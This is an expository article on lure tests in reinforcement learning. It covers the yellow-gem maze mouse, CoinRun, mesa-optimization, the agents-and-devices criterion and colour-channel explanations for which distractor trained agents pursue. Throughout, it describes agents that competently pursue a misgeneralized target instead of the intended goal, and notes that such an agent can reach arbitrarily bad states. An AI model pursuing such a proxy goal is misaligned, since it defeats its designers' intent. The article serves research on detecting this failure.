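# Testing what a trained agent pursues with distractors that resemble its goal

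## What a lure test is and what it is meant to settle

A lure test is an experiment on an agent that learned a task by trial and error. The experimenter adds something that resembles the training goal to the agent's surroundings and records where the agent goes. In one of the best-known examples, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained a simulated mouse to find its way through mazes to a yellow diagonal line. They then put the mouse into new mazes without further training. These mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line but no yellow line, and the mouse usually went to the gem.

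The gem has the old goal's colour, and the red line has its shape. If the designer wanted the mouse to collect lines, the red line still counts as the goal and the gem is a lure. A lure is an object or place that shares a surface feature with the trained goal but is not the goal. Lures are one kind of distractor, a term that covers any object irrelevant to the task, whether or not it looks like the goal.

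### How training leaves the goal open

At every step the mouse receives a picture of the maze and moves one square up, down, left or right. Its policy, the learned rule that turns the picture into a move, is a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that moves leading to reward become more frequent. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), which later repeated the experiment in a simpler maze, describes the original training. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching the line and nothing for anything else, and an attempt ended when it reached the line or after 500 steps. Mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The layout, the background and the position of the line changed at random between mazes, so memorizing a route would not help.

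In training, the rewarded object was always a yellow line, so a policy that went to yellow things and a policy that went to lines earned exactly the same points. The reward therefore did not distinguish the intended goal, which is what the designer rewarded and wants the agent to reach, from a rival goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize this, calling the rival a proxy goal. A maze is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than a fixed amount C short of the best possible true score. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training, and let ε be the margin by which a trained policy may miss the best training score. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1,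 they prove that whenever α ≤ ε, some policy stays within the margin in training but pursues the proxy at the expense of the true goal once distinguishing mazes become common. In the yellow-line mazes α was zero, so the theorem applies even when ε is zero, and a policy that goes to yellow gems can have a perfect training score. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Which policy training produces depends on what is easy to learn with that network and learning algorithm.

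A lure test is a situation designed to distinguish an agent's intended goal from distractors that resemble it. If the agent still acts competently in this new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. The thing it pursues instead is the misgeneralized target.

An example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows why the word "competently" matters. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization. With its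 view flipped, the agent could no longer do anything sensible, so its behaviour gives no evidence about a goal.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal criterion for misgeneralization. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a reward, averaged over possible rewards, with how probable it would be under policies with no goal, averaged over those policies. If the path is more probable on average under the goal-directed account and the true reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, the criterion assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to where the goal used to be. It assigned 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when started elsewhere. The criterion uses only paths, so it can be applied without access to the network.

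### Two questions about one choice

When the mouse turns towards the gem, an observer can ask what it is heading for and how it picks its moves. It may be heading for yellow things, gems, or things with some other property the gem has. It may pick its moves by feature-following, which means using a simple rule to approach a visible feature or direction without comparing routes, or by search, which means computing and comparing possible future moves or routes to a target before choosing an action. Discussions of lure tests often mix up these two questions, although any answer to one can go with any answer to the other.

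| | Feature-following | Search |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended goal** | A lunar lander steers by fixed rules towards the ground between two flags, which really do mark the landing pad | A puzzle-playing agent plans how to push boxes onto their targets |
| **Misgeneralized target** | The same lander steers by the same rules towards red ground, because every pad in training was red | A maze agent plans routes to red objects, because every door in training was red |

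The red-seeking lander is a thought experiment by Matthew Barnett, from the online post *malign generalization without internal search*. Three rules are enough to fly it: if red ground is to the left, it fires the right thruster slightly harder; if red ground is to the right, it fires the left thruster slightly harder; and if red ground is directly below, it eases off both. If a crater is painted red and the real pad blue, the lander descends into the crater. If the same rules respond to the flags instead of red ground, it lands on the real pad.

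*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. All doors in training are red, but the test maze has blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. An agent that learned "reach something red" would reliably navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

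The puzzle player is the only one of the four examples that is a real network whose internals researchers have examined. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which one careless push can make a level unsolvable. They set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They could read from the network's activations where the agent was going to push each box, several moves ahead. In one level, the activations first showed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Editing the activations changed what the agent did.

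The row of the table is easier to fill in than the column because behaviour is more direct evidence for it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. The training did not require the agents to rank objects this consistently, so it is reasonable to say that they have targets. But an agent that simply approaches crosses could get the same scores as one that plans a route to them.

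Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the goal of a mouse in a maze is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They find no general way to decide between a goal and a more finely specified version of it, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well some formal model fits the system. The warning is fair, but a lure test can work with less than they demand. It compares one description of the target with another, such as "yellow thing" with "line", and testing a further description requires a further lure.

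An agent may also show mistaken recognition, meaning that its target is the intended goal but it takes the lure for that goal. For simple agents this can be hard to tell from a misgeneralized target. Barnett points out that his lander locates the red ground perfectly well, and that calling it "mistaken" about the pad is only one way to model it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that receives a description of the state it should reach. The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal in its own learned representation, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. When the researchers made a patch of the environment match the goal in that representation, the agent often detoured through the patch on runs that still ended at the true goal. They interpret this as an implicit reward for similarity to the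 goal. If they are right, the goal and whatever looks like it differ only by degree for this agent, and there may be no sharp answer to which of them it pursues.

### Search and feature-following as ends of a scale

Hubinger and colleagues give the strictest definition of search in this literature. They call a system an optimizer if it looks through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Good results do not establish that a system is an optimizer, because the definition concerns its internal structure. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without running the kind of search its designer did. Bush and colleagues require less, since an agent meets their three conditions if it predicts and weighs the consequences of its plans by any method.

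Most researchers accept that there are cases in between. *searching for searching for search*, a LessWrong post, uses Abram Demski's distinction between selection, which generates and compares many options, and control, which acts on one option at a time. A thermostat is the standard example of control, but one could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". Neural networks blur the line further because they perform a limited number of steps before each output and have to approximate any long search with shortcuts. The post also attempts a definition that covers every kind of search, but describes the result as too broad to be useful.

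It is therefore better to ask how much a maze agent compares its options than whether it "really" searches. One policy might approach yellow and slide along any wall it meets. Another might compare the two corridors at a fork without looking past the next corner. Both fall somewhere between the lander and the Sokoban player in how much they compare.

The design of the network does not settle the matter either. The yellow-line mouse had a network with no memory from one step to the next, but that does not rule out planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports an internal plan with a causal effect on behaviour in a ResNet, a type of network that also lacks such memory.

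### Why the difference matters

An incompetent agent causes accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can, as Langosco and colleagues note, use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. How well those capabilities work in unfamiliar surroundings depends a good deal on how the agent chooses its actions.

Suppose the gem lies behind a long wall. A mouse whose only rule is to move towards yellow presses up against the wall and stays there. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this failure and cause it. A mouse that searches for a route to the gem turns away from it, walks around the wall and gets there. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a searching system computes its actions from its own objective, so it should keep serving that objective when conditions change, even if the designer intended a different one. They acknowledge that this rests on an assumption,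 and say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for an agent to have a coherent objective.

Barnett doubts that search is necessary. His lander is simple, but he imagines a much larger agent of the same kind, in which if-then rules call powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. This agent could be highly competent, and the fault would lie in the rules that decide which subroutine to call and when. Hubinger replied in the comments that this is still optimization, with an objective selected by the if-then rules. He also thought that capabilities robust enough to be dangerous probably do require optimization, though he remained unsure. Both allow for search somewhere inside a very capable agent, but they disagree about whether the search has to be the part that went wrong. The answer affects how the agent could be fixed, because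 an engineer might be able to read or even replace a searching network's target if it is held in an identifiable place, whereas a tangle of rules may have no such place.

### Goal misgeneralization without learned optimization

Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself runs a search for whatever serves its own objective. Much of the early worry about wrongly learned goals concerned such systems, but Langosco and colleagues say their work, including the yellow gem experiment, "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization. They hold that mesa-optimization and the pursuit of a wrong goal can each occur without the other. A network that learns to search might have the right objective, and an agent can pursue the wrong thing without searching, as the red-seeking lander would. They add that a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization could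 erase the distinction, which is one reason they chose a term that does not depend on optimization.

Shah and colleagues take the same position. Their definition requires only that one can view the agent's behaviour as performing some task well, not that the agent has an internal representation of a goal or uses explicit search. The same limit applies to the companion experiment by Langosco and colleagues in the platform game CoinRun, where the agent ran past a coin to the end of the level. If the designer wanted lines, the mouse's choice of the gem places it in the bottom row of the table but does not determine the column.

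## Writing down what each explanation predicts before the test

An experimenter who makes no predictions beforehand can make almost any explanation fit a mouse that walks up to a gem. The walk is more informative if the experimenter first turns each explanation into a model that assigns a probability to every move the mouse could make. A maze is useful to the extent that the models assign different probabilities to the moves in it.

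### Three models of an approach

A colour-following agent moves to the adjacent open square with the smallest straight-line distance to the matching colour. That distance is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the numbers of columns and rows still to cross. A wall affects the agent's choice only when it blocks the square the agent would otherwise move to.

A colour-searching agent instead counts steps along open squares. For each exit, it finds the shortest open route to whatever matches its target, then takes the exit with the fewest steps. This requires information about corridors it has not yet entered.

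For mistaken recognition, let q be the probability that the agent mistakes the lure for the goal on a given view. With probability q it acts as if the goal were where the lure is, and otherwise it ignores the lure. The model also needs a rule for choosing moves, which could be following or search. If the explanation is mistaken recognition, q should fall when the agent gets a better look, whereas an agent that pursues yellow things should still pursue a yellow gem it can see clearly.

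In an open room, the models all predict that the agent will take a shortest route to the lure. Suppose the lure is four squares east and three squares north of the agent. Each step east or north shortens both the straight-line distance and the route to the lure, and each step west or south lengthens both. A colour-searching agent takes one of the 35 possible seven-step routes. A colour-following agent also takes one of these routes, starting with a step east. An agent that mistakes the lure for the goal follows its own movement rule, which also takes it to the lure in seven steps. Even a thousand such walks would therefore show that the lure attracts the agent without showing which model explains the attraction.

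### A junction with three exits

Now the agent is at a junction with exits to the east, west and north. A lure with the goal's colour lies three squares to the east, but the east exit ends at a wall after one square. The only route to this lure takes 13 steps: one west, four south, four east and four north. A lure with the goal's shape lies six steps up the north corridor.

Colour-following predicts a step east, because that step brings the agent closer to the colour in a straight line. Colour search predicts a step west. Shape search and shape-following both predict a step north, so this maze cannot distinguish between them.

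Real policies are noisy, so suppose each model predicts that the agent will take that model's exit 80% of the time and each of the other exits 10% of the time.

| Model | East | West | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-following | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Colour search | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape search | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The experimenter runs the agent in ten independent mazes of this kind and flips half of them left to right, so that a habit of turning left is not mistaken for a preference. After undoing the flips, the experimenter counts seven choices of west, two of east and one of north. The probability of a particular sequence with these counts is 0.8⁷ × 0.1² × 0.1 under colour search and 0.1⁷ × 0.8² × 0.1 under colour-following. The ratio is 8⁵, or 32,768 to 1, in favour of colour search. Someone who initially thought colour-following was 100 times more likely than colour search should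 now think colour search is about 328 times more likely. The ratio of colour search to shape search is 8⁶, or 262,144 to 1.

These numbers depend on the 80% figure. If each model gave its own exit a probability of 50% and each other exit 25%, the same ten choices would favour colour search over colour-following by only 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The numbers also depend on the mazes being independent. A policy that always makes the same move in the same picture would make the same choice in ten copies of one maze, so those ten choices would count as one observation. Testing one agent on ten mazes gives evidence about that agent, not about agents trained the same way from a different seed.

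The favoured explanation can also fit poorly even when the ratio is large. An agent that picks exits at random, with a one-in-three chance for each, produces any particular sequence of ten choices with probability 1 in 59,049. The ten choices above are only about 12 times as probable under colour search as under this random agent. The ratio of 32,768 is large mostly because colour-following predicts the choices so badly, so it is worth including a random agent among the models from the start.

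### Cleverer rules that also go west

The ratio compares colour search with one crude rule, minimizing straight-line distance. A mouse following that rule would get stuck at many dead ends. The yellow-line mouse had to get through walled mazes to reach its gem, and Langosco and colleagues report that it only occasionally got stuck in a corner. The rule is therefore a poor model of this mouse, and the serious alternatives to search are better rules.

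An agent could follow the rule "approach the colour, but if a wall blocks the way, leave by the opposite exit" without ever comparing the lengths of two routes. It would go west in the junction maze. It would also go to the correct side in the flipped mazes, because flipping the maze moves the wall and the open route together. If this rule and search both predict west 80% of the time and the other exits 10% each, the ten choices favour neither explanation, and a thousand more choices at the same kind of junction would not help.

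A new maze would distinguish the rule from colour search. If the opposite exit leads nowhere and the open route starts to the north, an agent following the rule will still go west, while one searching for the colour will go north. Someone could then propose a rule that checks for dead ends a few squares ahead, and testing it would require a maze with longer dead ends. Each maze eliminates some rules. After enough mazes, any remaining rule has to take account of so much of the layout that it hardly differs from search, and the scale between the two becomes useful. Activations inside the network can also supply evidence of planning that choices at a junction cannot.

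The junction is even less useful for detecting mistaken recognition, because a mouse that mistakes the colour lure for its real goal and searches for a route to it goes west, just like a mouse whose real goal is the colour.

### Separating a mistake from a different target

To tell whether the agent made a mistake or was pursuing a different target, the experimenter has to change what the agent can see or what happens when it reaches the distractor. The simplest change is to include the real goal alongside the distractor. The original test had no yellow line, so the mouse may have gone to the gem as its second choice.

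Suppose a yellow line and a yellow gem stand side by side, equally far from the mouse. If the mouse goes to the line nearly every time, it can tell the two apart and prefers the line. It probably went to the gem in earlier tests because it mistook the gem for a line from a distance, or because the gem was its second choice. If it goes to the gem nearly every time, mistaken recognition is hard to defend, since a mouse that wants lines should not prefer an imitation. An even split would fit both a mouse that wants any yellow object and a mouse that wants lines but cannot tell them from gems.

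A mouse that chooses the line and the gem equally often may be unable to tell them apart. It receives the whole maze as a 64 by 64 pixel image, and the game grid is 25 squares wide, so each square is only two or three pixels across. At that size, a diagonal line and a gem of the same colour may look much alike. To test this, the experimenter could draw both objects larger or supply a sharper image. If the mouse then starts choosing the line, poor visibility explains the earlier split. If it still splits its choices, that is evidence for a target such as "yellow thing".

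However, a sharper image is also an unfamiliar one, and unfamiliar images can make a policy fail, as when the agent of Shah and colleagues got stuck after its view was flipped. A fairer comparison would train one group of agents on coarse images and another on sharp ones, both with yellow lines only, and then give each group the choice in the kind of image it was trained on.

The third change is to let the episode continue after the mouse reaches the gem. A mouse that mistook the gem for a line should leave once it discovers the mistake and look for the line, whereas a mouse that was pursuing yellow things should stay or move on to the next yellow thing.

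In CoinRun the episode ended when the agent touched the coin, and in the yellow-line mazes it ended when the agent reached the line. If the experimenter applies the same rule to the lure, the recording ends just when the explanations' predictions start to differ. An agent trained under this rule also has no experience of what comes after contact, so its behaviour there may not reflect any target. It would be better to train with a goal that reappears elsewhere in the maze after each contact, so that the agent practises moving on.

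Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show what a longer recording can add. In CoinRun, the coin had always been next to a wall at the end of the level, so the wall was also a possible target. The researchers made the wall permeable. An agent pursuing the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one passed through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

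In the other experiment, the agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it was distracted by the pictures of its collected keys in the top right corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

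The agent would have persisted whether key-shaped pictures were its target or it had merely mistaken them for loose keys, so its persistence is not evidence for either explanation over the other. Its network had no memory and received one frame at a time, so it could not register that earlier attempts had failed. A test of behaviour after contact therefore needs an agent with memory, or a lure that changes on contact. In the yellow-line maze, the gem would have to change to look less like a line while staying just as yellow.

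### The frog that snaps at small moving things

Philosophers have argued about a similar case for decades. The physiology paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) describes how a frog will starve surrounded by food that isn't moving. The frog picks its food by size and movement alone, leaping at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, so a bit of dangled meat or any other small moving object will fool it.

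Saying that a pellet from an air gun "fools" a frog into snapping at it assumes that the frog has made a mistake. Something in the frog's brain becomes active when a fly passes, and it may also become active when a pellet does. If that state represents flies, or food, the frog is wrong about the pellet. But if it represents small dark moving things, the frog is right about the pellet, and its target is just a poor stand-in for food. The case of the mouse and the gem can be described in the same two ways.

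One way to settle the matter would be to ask what the state is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* covers theories on which the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. For the frog, function does not narrow down the content much. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies and flies were food, so snapping at any of the three would have fed the frog. Similarly, the mouse's reward only ever came with yellow lines, so the reward does not settle what the mouse's target is.

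*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy problem. A theory has this problem if it permits several contents where science and common sense allow only one. The paper's example is a type of neuron whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People may disagree about which of these is right, but they are reluctant to accept all of them at once. Bergman, by contrast, had already argued that theories of this kind can tolerate some indeterminacy, and Bergman (2024) tries to work out how much and which kinds.

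In a lure test, the choice between two descriptions of the goal matters only if some further observation could separate them. If a frog snapped at a pellet, spat it out and from then on ignored pellets but not flies, that would favour the description that it was after food and had made a mistake. But if it treated pellets and flies alike at every distance, in every light, side by side and after any number of mouthfuls, "it wants flies and takes pellets for flies" and "it wants small dark moving things" would predict the same behaviour everywhere. An experimenter could then use whichever description was more convenient without losing anything.

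Side-by-side choices, sharper images and episodes that continue after contact could each still help tell the two explanations of the yellow-line mouse's behavior apart. The result would also matter to an engineer, because a better camera would help a mouse that misidentifies gems but not one that wants them. If no improvement to the picture ever changed the mouse's choices, that practical difference would disappear too.

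### Agents and devices

The calculation at the junction has a more general relative. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces actions. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to actions. An agent is whatever acts so as to achieve some goal. The formal criterion for goal misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues use comes from this work. In their notation, τ is the path, R is a possible reward, d is a possible device, and each η is a weight expressing how plausible that reward or device is beforehand:

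p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p_dev(τ | d)

If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

In these terms, the criterion requires a low test reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The same quantities also rank possible targets, because the probability of each reward R given the path τ is proportional to η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R).

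In a small example, Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device explanations of a triangle that moves one square at a time on a grid with four coloured balloons. The agents have one of the balloons as a goal and usually make a best move towards it. The devices react only to the kind of square directly in front of them and to their own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules.

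Suppose the triangle moves ten squares in a straight line over empty floor, towards the red balloon and away from the others. If it is an agent, the chance of each further correct move rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and eventually 10/11, as evidence accumulates that this agent rarely errs. The product is 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so the total probability of the path is about 1/44. If the triangle is a device, the first move has a chance of 1/4, the second 2/5, and the tenth 10/13, for a product of 1/286. The ratio is 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent, which gives a probability of about 87% that the triangle is one.

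A red-following triangle would have moved in exactly this way. It would also count as an agent, because the devices in this comparison cannot see a balloon across the room and so cannot follow one. The observer does the search in the formula, working out the best moves for each goal to see whether the path matches them. A system that matches those moves by following a simple rule gets the same score as one that plans.

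Orseau and colleagues do not intend otherwise. One of their examples is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. The network is entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. In their grid, a triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have done was still classified as an agent, while one that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. A device in this sense can also be quite successful, since a wall-following rule of that kind would eventually reach any target in the mouse's mazes, which have no loops.

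The grid-world test of the criterion by Langosco and colleagues covered four kinds of path on a 20×20 grid. The second and third columns of the table give negative natural logarithms, so a lower number means that the description fits the path better, and a difference of 15 corresponds to a ratio of about 3 million to 1.

| Kind of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent given path) |
|---|---|---|---|
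| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The researchers scripted these paths to imitate what trained policies might do, and no trained network produced them. The three that scored 0.9999 were shortest routes to some square. The wandering path moved randomly for 50 steps, except that it joined the memorized route if it crossed it. The test therefore compared shortest routes with near-random motion, and the criterion separated them easily. The test included nothing in between, such as a policy that approaches a colour and slides along walls. As in the balloon grid, the devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their last move.

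The criterion therefore separates goal-directed behaviour from aimless behaviour, but not search from a good heuristic, so a score of 0.9999 is not evidence of planning. To distinguish search from a heuristic with the same mathematics, an experimenter would have to replace the devices with a set of feature-following rules that can see the lure, and use mazes in which those rules and the shortest routes diverge. The junction calculation does this on a small scale. Scaling it up is difficult because, as Langosco and colleagues concede of their own version, sensible weights over possible goals are hard to choose, and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

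### Forecasts about one maze agent

In early 2023 Alex Turner's team was studying the network of another mouse trained by Langosco and colleagues. Turner, under the username TurnTrout, posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a list of questions about the mouse that asked other people to commit to predictions in advance. The mouse had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze, but in the tests the cheese could be anywhere.

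The team had already finished its first round of experiments and had recorded its own predictions along the way to guard against hindsight bias. Readers made their predictions before the results came out. Many of the questions concerned mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split.

One question asked what the network had learned, and offered three answers whose probabilities had to add up to 100%. Five readers gave these figures:

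| Reader | A single objective that it plans over | Several goals, active in different contexts | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| E | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Reader A had talked to the team about its results and warned of being "a bit spoiled". Reader E seems to have answered later than the rest, after working on a network trained for a related game.

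*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later reported that the network pursues multiple context-dependent goals. Reader C had given that answer the highest probability, and Reader E had given it a very low one. But the people who wrote the question also judged the outcome. The distinction between several goals and "something weirder" was never precise, so Reader B's refusal to give a probability for the middle option was reasonable.

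The question's option "a single objective that it plans over" also combines the agent's target with how it chooses moves, so a mouse that has one target but doesn't plan fits only "something weirder". Asking about the two separately would have produced forecasts that were easier to learn from.

Some of the other forecasts directly addressed the difference between following and search. Reader A expected the straight-line distance to the cheese to matter, but not the distance through the maze. Reader D gave a 70% chance that the mouse would take the cheese more often when it was closer to the decision square in a straight line, and a 73% chance that it would do so when the cheese was fewer steps away. The team's data later linked both distances to the choice. Reader D also gave a 40% chance that any effect of the number of steps would be an artefact. A noisy mouse is more likely to complete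 a short run of correct moves than a long one, so the number of steps could predict success even if the mouse never took it into account.

Reader A also proposed a maze that would test for search while keeping the cheese in the top right, where it was in training. Two long branches both end there, and the experimenter switches the cheese from one to the other. A mouse that searches for a route should change branches every time the cheese moves, while one that merely heads up and to the right has no reason to. If the mouse didn't change branches, it would be hard to blame an unfamiliar cheese position.

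The most usable forecasts gave a number that could turn out wrong. One reader was 75% confident that, in very large mazes with the cheese at the top left or bottom right, the mouse would reach it less than 33% of the time within the number of steps it usually took to reach cheese in the top right corner. Another reader's forecast, "the policy wanders", is much harder to score.

A further comment on the thread suggested writing forecasts as conditionals that state what the forecaster expects if an assumption holds and what they expect if it does not. Otherwise, when a prediction fails, they can drop whichever assumption they like least and keep their favourite. For the three-exit junction, the forecast could be that the mouse will go west in at least six of the ten mazes if it searches for the colour, and east in at least six if it follows the colour. If no exit reaches six, none of the three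 models describes the mouse well. Under the 80% assumption, a colour-searching mouse would go west at least six times in about 97% of such experiments, compared with about 8% for a mouse choosing at random.

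## Choosing a lure that shares colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues tested the mouse trained to reach a yellow line by putting a yellow gem and a red line in every maze, so the mouse had to choose between an object that shared the goal's colour and one that shared its shape. If the maze had contained only the gem, a visit to it would have shown that the gem attracts the mouse, but not whether a line would attract it more. The researchers placed both objects at random, so a habit of heading for one part of the maze could not favour either.

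The mouse went to the gem in 89% of the 102 cases that the researchers counted. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 81% to 94%. The researchers excluded cases in which the mouse had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, because touching the line would not show what the mouse was pursuing. They do not report excluding mazes in which the gem blocks the way to the line. A mouse heading for the line would run into the gem first in those mazes, so a fair count would leave them out too.

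### Earlier tests for shape and colour bias

Developmental psychologists devised this kind of choice for children. In 1988, Barbara Landau and colleagues showed that infants tend to assume a new word refers to an unfamiliar object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) adapted the test for agents that learn words in a simulated 3D world. In each episode, the agent saw two rotating objects in a room and received a one-word instruction. It was rewarded for bumping into the object that matched the word and penalised for bumping into the other.

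Most words named either a shape or a colour, but a few were ambiguous. "Dax", for example, was always paired with a black pencil, and the agent saw no other black objects or pencils in training. In the test, the agent was given the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. It had never seen blue objects or forks in training, so each lure combined one feature of the dax with one new feature, and neither was obviously less familiar.

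The outcome depended on the other words the agent had learned:

| Vocabulary in training | Choice in the test |
|---|---|
| 8 colour words | Strong bias towards colour |
| 8 colour words and 8 shape words | Bias towards colour |
| 20 shape words | Bias towards shape |

The agent with a balanced vocabulary still favoured colour. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because colour is directly present in the pixel values, while the network has to work out shape from many pixels together. The agent with 20 shape words learned more shape words than the balanced agent and no colour words, so comparing the two does not show which change mattered.

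Image classifiers had shown the opposite bias. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave each network pictures of a probe object, an object with the same shape and an object with the same colour, and recorded which of the two the network treated as more like the probe. On their main set of pictures, which controlled for object size and background, 15 networks picked the shape match 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The networks differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, and they classified photographs almost equally well. On a second set of pictures, collected from the web, the shape match was picked 96% of the time.

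Hill and colleagues attribute this shape bias to the training data, because ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour. If they are right, the yellow-line mouse's preference for the gem is unsurprising, since its training did not require it to use shape. But the size of the shape bias differed a good deal between the two sets of pictures, so a percentage measured with one pair of lures depends on the lures as well as the network.

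### What the mouse could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began their 2023 study with the original code and then inspected the images the mouse receives. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking completely erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. Objects that remained visible covered one to four pixels. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

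A rough calculation shows how much the missing objects could matter. If the line is visible in 50% of mazes and the gem in 80%, independently, the mouse sees both objects in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. A mouse with no preference, which goes to the only object it can see and otherwise splits its choices evenly, would reach the gem first in 65% of mazes. A mouse that always takes the gem when it can see it would reach it first in 85%. The measured 89% is well above 65% and within sampling error of 85%, so the preference for the gem was probably real. However, only about 41 of the 102 cases would have offered a choice between two visible objects.

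The shrinking affected training too, because the goal was a line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect the mouse may have learned a fallback for mazes where it could not see the goal, such as following the left wall. A mouse following a wall in a test maze will touch whichever object it reaches first, whatever its colour or shape.

To remove these problems, they redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, with red, green and blue each set to either 0 or the maximum of 255. They fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the only way to the other. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000.

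The simpler maze is good for finding out what an agent is heading for, but it removes most of the evidence about how the agent picks its moves. A trained agent needs only four steps on average to reach an object. Without dead ends, an agent that approaches a colour and slides along walls would probably do about as well as one that searches for a route.

### Green lines and blue lines

The first agent trained in the new maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the original mouse had. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent ran the same 1,000 test mazes. Most had a strong preference for the gem. Several had no preference but still navigated well.

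When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line to the gem, though others still chose the gem. A simple preference for colour over shape would not explain why the green line attracted many agents more than the red one did, since neither is yellow. When the researchers used a blue line, some agents navigated much worse.

The likely explanation lies in the form in which the picture reaches the network. It arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, known as colour channels. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue channel. An agent could therefore learn to find the yellow line through the red channel alone or through the green channel alone, and it would earn the same reward either way. On a black background, where every channel is zero, the test objects would appear as follows:

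| Objects in the test maze | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Line and gem | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Line and gem |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |
| Blue line and yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |

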